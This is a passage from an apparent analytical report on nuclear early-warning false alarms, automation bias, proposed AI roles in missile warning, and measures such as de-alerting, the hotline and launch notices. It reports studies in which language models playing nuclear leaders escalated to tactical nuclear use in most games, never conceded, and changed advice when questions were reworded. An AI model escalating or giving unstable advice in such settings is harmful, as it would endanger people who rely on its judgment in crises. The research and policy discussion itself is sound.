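Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after the unit moved. The display was off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute later he fired without the permission his orders required.

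Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account deserves some caution. A Canadian government team, which had no access to the unit or its crew, found no evidence of premeditation. It blamed senior Iranian officials as well as the operator, partly because the officials had left the airspace open while expecting an attack.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it. The Tornado shootdown is a fairly clear example of the first error. The crew of the Vincennes trusted each other's reports over the computer's data, so that shootdown is not a clear example. In the shootdown of flight 752, the operator had no obvious reason to suspect his display, and firing without permission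 was a separate mistake.

Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem. After many false alarms, people start to ignore warnings or switch them off, and may dismiss a real one. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on Guam. US investigators found that the aviation authorities had restricted a system that could have warned controllers the aircraft was too low, because it produced too many nuisance alarms. In laboratory tests published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true.

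Every missile warning of an attack on the United States has been false, so an officer who judged new warnings by past ones would never respond. NORAD's rules therefore require a conference for any ambiguous signal, regardless of what the duty officer expects.

Better equipment can make automation bias worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors from this bias when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This may have happened with Patriot. Hawley writes that the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War led to complacency, and that the Army then reduced both crew experience and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the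 skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

### What the experiments found

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students working without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the test events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to report them, although the gauges were still in front of them.

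The largest study in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

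People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn plausibly interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence. But these figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how willing people were to follow advice, not how often they made mistakes. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

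In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where the picture gave enough information to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested, and whether it was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

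This result is encouraging, and the researchers cautiously suggest that military education and AI training may explain it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the public, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did.

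The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far more common error than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with advice, and the study's total is 516. If that total excluded trials in which the advice matched, the cadets must have got nearly nine in ten of the aircraft in those rounds wrong at first, which doesn't fit their practice scores.

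None of these experiments closely resembles a missile warning. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, while an officer on watch may go years without seeing a convincing false attack. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which is hard to recreate in a 12-minute survey.

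### When a human check works

The nuclear alarms suggest five conditions for a useful human check: access to raw data, a second source, time, permission to doubt, and no penalty for a correct refusal. The table compares these conditions with what happened when crews fired.

| Condition | False alarms that officers rejected | Shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Good in 1979; partial in 1980 and 1983 | Good on the Vincennes, but key people did not look; the radar display was itself wrong for flight 752 |
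| A second source | Other sensors in 1979 and 1980; nothing reliable in Petrov's first minutes | Poor links for the Tornado and flight 752; for the F/A-18, a second battery with the same fault |
| Time | Several minutes before anyone had to consider firing | About a minute for the Tornado, less for flight 752, under four for the Vincennes |
| Permission to doubt | Part of the job in 1979 and 1980; disputed in 1983 | Discouraged by Patriot training; present on the Vincennes; flight 752's operator had orders to wait |
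| No penalty for a correct refusal | No known penalty in 1979 or 1980; Petrov got a reprimand, officially over his logbook | Little evidence, since these crews fired |

Raw data helps only if someone has the job of looking at it. At least two people on the Vincennes could have read the correct altitude from their consoles. Crowe recommended putting the altitude on the large shared screen, which could not show it at the time. Requiring a named person to read out the altitude before the captain fires might have helped even more.

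A second source helps only if it can contradict the first and the person deciding learns of the contradiction. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the aircraft to be an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, a more advanced ship, had better information.

The time left after operators complete a check is a more useful measure than the number of minutes they have. In November 1979, officers noticed in less than 60 seconds that the sensors contradicted the warning, and they did not have to do anything irreversible at the end of that minute. The Patriot crew had about as long, which left almost no time after a check.

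Operators need training in doubting the system as well as rules that allow it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. By contrast, Chatham House reports that Bruce Blair, who knew Petrov a little, believed nobody had conditioned him to accept the computer's assessment as final. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications, although Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

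The condition about penalties has the weakest support, since Petrov reported a false alarm without any assurance that his superiors would thank him. But the incentives on the Vincennes did favor firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, with two missiles that its crew failed to stop, killing 37 sailors. The Navy relieved the Stark's captain of command and reprimanded him. New rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first, and the inquiry listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers. A captain could reasonably conclude that waiting was riskier for both his career and his ship.

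The crews who fired were also all in or near combat and expecting an attack, whereas the officers of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were in a sometimes tense peace and found a surprise attack hard to believe. This difference may matter more than any of the five conditions. The officers' scepticism in peacetime does not show that they would be as sceptical in a war.

The shootdowns are also a selected group, because a crew that correctly holds its fire rarely prompts an inquiry. The day before the Vincennes shootdown, another American ship warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. Patriot crews let tens of thousands of allied flights pass. Mistaken shootdowns still happen, even with newer equipment and long experience. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that an American cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024.

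### Would a sceptical operator weaken deterrence?

Encouraging operators to doubt their equipment carries serious risks. An enemy that believes a duty officer may dismiss a true warning has more reason to attempt a surprise attack. If the attack comes and the officer does dismiss the warning, the country could lose its land-based missiles, or its leaders could lose the few minutes they needed to escape.

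People do dismiss true warnings. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took the call was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The officer had little training and no second source, so he lacked most of what makes a human check useful. He also had an innocent explanation ready, but so will an officer who has seen a hundred false alarms.

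Letting officers reject warnings probably has little effect on deterrence. An attacker cannot choose who is on duty or know what that person will decide. Even if officers wrongly rejected one true warning in ten, the attacker would still face a nine-in-ten chance that the warning got through, and would face the submarines, which would survive in either case.

The human check's effect on safety depends on the base rate. Take the earlier illustration of 2,700 false alarms for each real attack, and suppose that officers reject 99 per cent of false alarms and, wrongly, 10 per cent of real ones. They would then stop about 27,000 false alarms for every real attack to which they delayed the response. In the example of a serious crisis, where one alarm in six is real, they would stop about 50. These rejection rates are invented, and officers would probably do worse in a crisis. The two errors also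 do different amounts of harm, but someone who wants to remove the human check has to argue that delaying the response to a real attack is many times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

The objection is stronger in air defence, where a ship or battery that waits too long may be destroyed and has no second force to retaliate with. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. It prevented further mistakes, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

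Missile-warning officers do not need the power to veto an alarm. They can pass it on and say that it is probably false and why, which is roughly what Petrov did by telephone. If they are wrong, people at other posts still have the alarm and can change the assessment as radar data come in. This loses less time than suppressing the alarm would, but it leaves leaders with a harder decision, especially in Russia, where they might have only ten minutes. Officers should also say how confident they are in their judgment, which Petrov did not do.

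## Deciding what to automate with AI

Officers who judge a warning already depend on computers to turn sensor signals into tracks and displays. AI could take over more of the work, but the arguments for and against this differ by task. A warning system has to detect possible launches, combine data from different sensors and assess whether the data indicate an attack. Someone must then advise the leader, who must decide whether to launch.

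AI in this setting mostly means machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out.

### What AI does at each stage in 2026

AI has advanced furthest in detection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with.

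Plans for combining sensor data are more ambitious. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to propose software that would merge satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. The call, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires new data to reach users within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. It shows what the Pentagon wants from such software, but *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, so it may never form part of nuclear warning.

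The request also covers assessment. The software should attribute events to particular actors and issue alerts with confidence scores. It should be able to run with an analyst "in the loop", with a human "on the loop", or automatically. A person in the loop has to approve each action, while a person on the loop can only step in to stop one. In 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down an American F/A-18 before anyone stopped it.

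AI has a smaller role in advice so far. The Federation of American Scientists expects that AI may spread to decision-support tools as confidence in it grows. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and help orders get through. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Russia and China publish much less about their plans.

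### What AI could improve

AI would probably be most useful for distinguishing launches from natural events. Satellites record sunlight on clouds every day, and hundreds of real rockets fly each year, so engineers have plenty of examples of both. Software trained on these examples might have recognised the reflections that probably caused the Soviet alarm of 1983. Better software could reduce both false alarms and missed launches, whereas a stricter criterion on an old detector reduces false alarms but misses more launches.

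Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. The American system already did this in 1980, so AI would refine an existing check. A match can identify the type of missile but not why someone fired it.

Faster cross-checking would help with computer faults. In November 1979, officers took up to a minute to notice that the satellite and radar data did not match the display. Software could make that comparison in seconds, even without AI, because it only has to check whether each missile on the screen has a matching sensor report. Agahi adds that AI could spot faulty sensors, so officers would know sooner whether they can trust a lack of detections.

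A language model might have been useful in 1995. Norway had announced its research rocket in several ways, but a radar crew had no time to look for the announcements. A model could search such notices in several languages and show the crew any that matched the launch site and time. An officer can check a notice in a few seconds. The model should not be able to cancel the alarm itself, because an attacker could file a false notice.

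All this might give leaders more time, though probably not much. AI cannot bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner. The November 1979 conference took almost six minutes to reach its finding, about half of the 12 minutes NTI thinks a president would have at most. But people spent much of that time consulting one another, and cutting those conversations short would remove a check.

### What AI could make worse

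Nobody has data on a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers can use real launches to train software to recognise a rocket plume, but they have to use simulations to train it to recognise an attack. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate synthetic data in a bidder's favour. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation, and software trained on similar ones would probably have rated it very likely to be a real attack.

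The lack of data also makes confidence scores misleading. Suppose that half of the training examples are attacks, and that the software gives a signal a score of 99.9 per cent. On those examples the score is accurate, which means the signal is 999 times as likely to come from an attack as from something else. Now suppose that only one in 50,000 of the signals the software receives in service comes from an attack. The chance that this one does is then about 2 per cent:

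999 / (999 + 49,999) ≈ 0.02

Engineers cannot correct the score in this way because nobody knows how often attacks happen. Computers also gave false alarms very high ratings in 1960 and 1983.

Testing cannot quickly establish how often a system will raise serious false alarms. If such alarms occur at random, the system must run for about 300 years without one before its engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one a century. They could replay recorded sensor data through the software, but the recordings cover only a few decades and some come from sensors that no longer exist.

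AI may also make errors harder to notice. In June 1980, contradictory displays helped officers recognise a computer fault. Software designed to produce a single coherent picture could hide such contradictions. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from, which should help if officers have time to read them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that an AI-driven decision process can reinforce its own assumptions and spread its errors while appearing precise.

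Merging the sensors also creates a new common-cause failure. If one model interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in the model or an intruder who tampers with it can make the two sources wrongly agree. Officers would need to see the raw data from each sensor separately for the second sensor to remain an independent check on the first.

Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning to a forum in New York that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options. This could happen if commanders shorten their procedures to match the software, or if each side expects the other to act faster. Automation bias would make the problem worse, because an officer with only seconds to review an assessment will find it hard not to accept it. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in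 February 2026 as an example of the danger of relying on unverified AI assessments, but the example is weak because AI's role in the strike is still disputed.

| Use of AI | Error it could reduce | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying heat and radar signals | Natural events that look like launches; launches the sensors miss | Mistakes about missiles or natural events unlike the training examples |
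| Comparing displays with raw sensor data | Computer faults and stray test data | Few, if officers can still look at the sensors themselves |
| Searching launch notices | Real rockets that look like attacks | A missed attack, if the attacker files a false notice |
| Merging all sensors into one picture | Attacks that give each sensor only a weak signal | False agreement between sensors |
| Scoring the chance of an attack | Inconsistent human estimates | Confidence that nobody has tested against a real attack |
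| Recommending a response | Options that tired or frightened people overlook | A faster response to a false alarm |

The first three uses seem worth pursuing because engineers can test them on real events and an officer can check the result without redoing the work. The case for the last two is much weaker, since AI would replace human judgment where it has the least data to learn from.

### Perimeter

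The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation in the 1980s without any machine learning. Its backup system, Perimeter, was meant to guarantee a response even if a first strike killed the leadership.

Perimeter's hardware is its best-documented part. Engineers replaced a missile's warhead with a radio transmitter so that the missile could broadcast launch orders as it flew over the country. Flight tests began in 1979. In a full test in November 1984, the signal launched an ICBM, and the system went on duty in early 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

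The operating rules of the Soviet Perimeter system are known mainly from people who worked on it, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who was a source for David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). By this account, the machinery could gather evidence of an attack and relay the order, but officers in a deep bunker still had to start the launch.

It is less certain whether a fully automatic version ever existed. In interviews by an American contractor in the early 1990s, some former Soviet officials described one as working, while the missile designer Viktor Surikov said the leadership had rejected it. Podvig concludes that it never operated, which fits Yarynich's account. There is no public evidence that the current system uses AI.

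Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But a false alarm could also persuade the leadership to activate the system. A few officers would then have to interpret whatever happened next, though they could not launch without evidence of nuclear explosions.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. In their earlier survey experiments, British members of parliament and the public tended to find a threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because a leader who has handed over control cannot back down. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that handing over control also removes the chance to stop a mistake. In the mid-1970s, nearly all of about thirty Soviet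 command centres ignored a false order to go on combat alert, which an automatic system would have obeyed.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information used to make it.

| Commitment | Key wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
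| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | A later administration can replace it |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | It states a policy, with no ban or penalty |
| France and the United Kingdom | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | How much involvement is enough |
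| United States and China, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and any means of verification |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | It does not bind states |

The word "informing" matters most for false alarms. The American, British and French statements use it, so they appear to cover at least some early-warning work. The US-Chinese understanding omits it, so a president could personally order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack and still comply with the understanding's wording. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, nevertheless sees the understanding as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in a launch.

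US legislation is also limited. The 2025 act mentions safeguards in general and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision, which comes at the end of the process. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

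The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed of these texts. The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also lists shorter response times, malfunctions, intrusion and hallucinations (false outputs that AI presents as fact) as possible causes of accidental use. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, after a committee vote of 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

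*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted for the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, a year after affirming much the same principle with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reported that a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. Four nuclear-armed states (Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) opposed it, and no nuclear-armed state abstained. The other five apparently objected more to rules about their nuclear forces than to rules about military AI.

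On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

These promises would mean more if governments specified what a person must be able to do. An officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's summary is involved in the decision, but cannot check the summary against the sensor data. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such weaknesses. For early warning,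 a useful minimum would be to let the officer see each sensor's data separately and have time to reject the machine's assessment.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of eight fictional countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

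In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

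The effect of the deadline is the most relevant result for missile warning, where time is always short. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues asked models for advice in a military crisis and found that their answers were often inconsistent, and that just rewording the question could change the recommendation. A model whose assessment of an alarm depends on how the report is worded would be a poor safeguard.

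Otherwise, these experiments show little about early warning. The models chose moves in a confrontation that the game presented as real, so they did not have to work out from sensor data whether an attack was happening. A game also carries no real consequences, and its rules may reward aggression. Companies have since replaced the models in both sets of games with more capable ones, which may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of scenarios, including proliferation and arms control, but judging whether a warning is false is not one of its main categories.

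A better test would give models the raw reports from many alarms, nearly all of them false, and count both the false alarms they accepted and the simulated attacks they dismissed. The researchers would have to invent new cases, because Petrov's story is so widely known that a model given a new satellite system's report of five missiles might recognise the story and repeat his answer.

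## Limiting what an alarm can set off

Officers will not always reject a false alarm in time, so it matters what their own side does while they are checking. Bomber crews who have started their engines can shut them down, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

### From starting engines to firing missiles

The American response to a warning in 1980 had several steps, and all but the last were reversible.

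| Step | Who could order it | What it protected | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bomber and tanker engines | SAC's duty officer | Aircraft that would have minutes to escape | Shut the engines down |
| Launch a command aircraft | Duty officers, under standing procedures | The ability to give orders after an attack | Land it |
| Send bombers into the air | SAC's commander | The bombers | Let them turn back, as they would without further orders |
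| Fire missiles | The president | Missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos | Impossible |

The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported after the June alarms that bombers could not fly past a "failsafe" line in the far north without a direct order from the president. They could therefore take off to escape an attack on their bases without going on to attack the enemy.

The military's response to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 went as far as launching command aircraft. According to the National Security Archive, The New York Times also reported that missile crews had gone on a higher state of alert in June 1980 and that submarine crews had been informed. The Pentagon's fact sheet mentioned neither of these steps, but it described a new limit under which NORAD's commander had to judge that the country was "under attack" before the forces could go beyond basic precautions.

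SAC took such precautions on more occasions than the famous alarms. According to Brown's background notes from June 1980, duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches, but a few lasted long enough, or looked odd enough, for SAC to alert its crews or start engines.

Hart and Goldwater accepted the need for such precautions but recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from the job of responding. This limit is sensible because an officer responsible for saving the bombers has a reason to believe the warning.

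Precautions carry their own risks. In the 1960s SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, until crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. But precautions also make it easier to wait, because a president whose bombers and command aircraft are already flying has less to lose by letting another ten minutes pass.

The United States took its bombers off alert in the early 1990s and put their weapons in storage. This greatly reduced the risk of a runway accident, but it also leaves a president with fewer useful responses to a sudden alarm short of firing missiles.

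### How a precaution looks from the other side

Bombers taking off to escape an attack look much like bombers taking off to begin one, so their takeoff could start the chain reaction that reporters asked the Pentagon about in 1980.

A simple model shows when it would matter. Suppose that each time one side raises its alert, the other responds in kind with probability p. A single false alarm then leads, on average, to this many alerts in total:

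1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If each alert has a probability p of triggering an alert on the other side, a p of 0.1 gives an average of 1.1 alerts, counting the first, so the first alert usually triggers no others. If p is 0.5, the average is two, and if p is 0.9, it is ten. These values of p are invented, and in reality p would probably rise with each round as both sides became more frightened.

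In 1979 and 1980 p was probably low. The alarms were short, and the Soviet leadership seems to have learned of the November alarm from the newspapers. After the June alarms, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes. This was an exaggeration, since nobody had asked the president for a launch order. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, raised the alerts with Secretary of State Edmund Muskie in mid-June, and Muskie replied that human judgment prevented any danger of war. None of this suggests that Soviet forces had reacted at the time.

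But SAC did start engines in response to some Soviet tests, so half of the loop was already operating in peacetime, and a crisis could have completed it. Under the NORAD formula Blair described, a Soviet alert caused by an American false alarm might have counted as evidence that the alarm was real.

The safest precautions are therefore quick to end and hard for the other side to see. Starting engines meets both conditions fairly well. The Pacific Command's aircraft met neither condition. They took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack and then flew for hours.

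### Giving leaders more time

Taking missiles off high alert means changing them physically so that a launch takes hours or days instead of minutes. Crews could remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed a milder method that uses a safety switch already protecting maintenance crews in American silos. Someone would have to visit each silo to turn the switch back before the missile could be launched.

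A launch delay has to be physical to be of much use. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes at most, so the agreement gave neither leader any useful time.

A government could instead leave its missiles ready but plan not to fire on warning. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argued that all nuclear-armed states should rule out using nuclear weapons until they have confirmed a nuclear detonation on their own soil. Kimball reasoned that much of the American and Russian forces would survive even a massive attack and could still devastate the attacker.

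*The Aftermath* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, counts 400 deployed American ICBMs with one warhead each. Those warheads are about a quarter of the 1,550 that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country to deploy. An attacker would need at least 400 warheads to destroy the ICBMs, and probably more because some would miss or fail, and the attack would leave the submarines at sea untouched.

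Waiting for detonations before responding protects against errors by any sensor or officer, but someone with the authority to order a response has to survive, along with a way of sending the order. A missile from a nearby submarine could kill the president within minutes, so the plan depends on a clear line of succession and on command posts that an attacker can't easily destroy. Leaders would also have to establish whether an explosion was part of an attack and who was responsible.

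A plan is also easier to abandon than a physical change is to reverse. A president who has promised to wait may decide otherwise when the screens show 1,400 missiles, and the other side can't check the promise in advance. If the warheads are in storage, the president can't launch them within ten minutes.

### The danger of going back on alert

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that each government would want its missiles ready again when a crisis began. If one started first, the other might think it was preparing to attack, and might strike before the work was finished. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave this as a reason for keeping American missiles on alert.

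Suppose the United States needs two days to make 400 silo missiles ready to launch, and only 200 are ready after one day. An attack at that point looks attractive because the United States could launch at most 200 of them before the warheads landed. But this matters only if the United States planned to launch on warning. If it planned to wait, the attack would destroy about as many missiles whether or not they were ready. The race to go back on alert is therefore much less dangerous when a country has decided to rely on its submarines to retaliate.

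The objection still applies, because missiles that are ready to retaliate are also ready for a first strike, and preparing them could still frighten the other side. The objection is stronger for Russia, which keeps more of its warheads on land-based missiles. Each side would also want proof that the other was not secretly ahead, which normally requires inspections. FAS considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon.

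The United States has kept its bombers off alert for more than 30 years despite this problem. FAS estimates that crews could load hundreds of stored weapons onto them within days or weeks, and doing so in a crisis would send the kind of signal described in the objection. The long record is some evidence in favour of the policy, though nobody has yet tested it by reloading the bombers in a serious crisis.

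On balance, the case for taking silo missiles off alert looks good for a country whose submarines can survive an attack, but considerably weaker for a country without such submarines.

### The hotline

Extra time is more useful if leaders can use it to learn something. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up a direct link between their leaders. The Stanley Center (2020), an American peace foundation, traces the idea to a US working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication.

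The hotline was a teletype link for written messages, not a telephone. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Satellite circuits came later.

The hotline was reliable but slow compared with a missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper from about 1977, estimates that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an official message had usually taken about ten minutes. If the Soviet side was equally fast, one question and one answer would take about 30 minutes, the flight time of an ICBM. By comparison, officers assessed the November 1979 alarm in less than six minutes.

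The paper also describes the link as infrequently used since the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The link suited that war, which lasted several days and so left time for an exchange of letters.

### The 1971 agreement and the secret codes

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to guard its own weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other at once if a nuclear weapon might have gone off by accident or if its warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Each also had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

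Five years later they added a protocol to speed up these messages. Both sides held the full text of six prepared messages, so the sender only had to transmit a word and a number. The protocol came into force in March 1977, and according to the National Security Archive it may have been entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation |
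| ATOM 222 | Our warning system has detected unidentified objects; please explain |
| ATOM 333 | We have detected interference with our warning system or its communications; please explain |
| ATOM 444 | One of our missiles, without a nuclear weapon, has gone off course |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident; please explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we want to prevent you from misreading our actions |

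A government that received one of the three requests for an explanation had to urgently send whatever appropriate information it had. It could decide what to send in response to the other messages.

The codes saved the time needed to write and translate the first message, but reaching the president, who had to approve every American message, and translating a detailed reply still took time. No public record shows either side sending one of the codes. The alarm off Oregon in October 1979 seems to fit ATOM 222 well, but it was over within minutes, and Odom's memos on it do not mention the hotline.

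A more basic problem with asking a suspected attacker for an explanation is that a government would deny launching anything whether or not it had. By Bayes' rule, a denial that is about equally likely in both cases barely changes the odds of an attack.

A reply is much more useful if the recipient can check it. If Moscow had answered that the object was an old rocket stage and had given its orbit, the Americans could have compared that orbit with their radar data. An admission that a missile is on its way is also believable, since no attacker gains by drawing attention to it. ATOM 444 may therefore have been the most valuable of the six codes, although it covered a rare event.

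### Advance notice of launches

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every ICBM and SLBM launch at least 24 hours ahead. Each notice gives the launch area, the expected impact area and the planned date, and the launch must take place within four days of that date. Norway's note about its research rocket gave a window of 27 mornings. The permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow exchange the notices.

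The 1988 agreement would have helped with the Soviet launches from the Kurils in March 1980. The 1971 agreement did not cover them because the missiles were heading for Kamchatka, not the United States. Under the 1988 rules, American officers would have known the planned impact area before the computer drew a threat fan over Alaska and Oregon.

Advance notice works well because tracking can confirm it. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but tracking would show if the missile left the announced path, and one announced test could not account for hundreds of launches. The agreement's main gap is that it covers strategic missiles but not research rockets, so it would not have applied to the Norwegian launch in 1995. A notice must also reach the officers who watch the screens, and Norway's apparently did not.

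This is the most successful of the information agreements. It has survived several bad periods in US-Russian relations, including Russia's suspension of New START in 2023. The Serbian broadcaster B92 reported in *Moscow admits* that, after a later test of an American Minuteman III, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the agreement "is working".

### The joint warning centre

In June 2000, the United States and Russia agreed on a more ambitious measure, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work together and share satellite and radar data on missile launches. Officers from both countries had already worked together in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted the warning computers.

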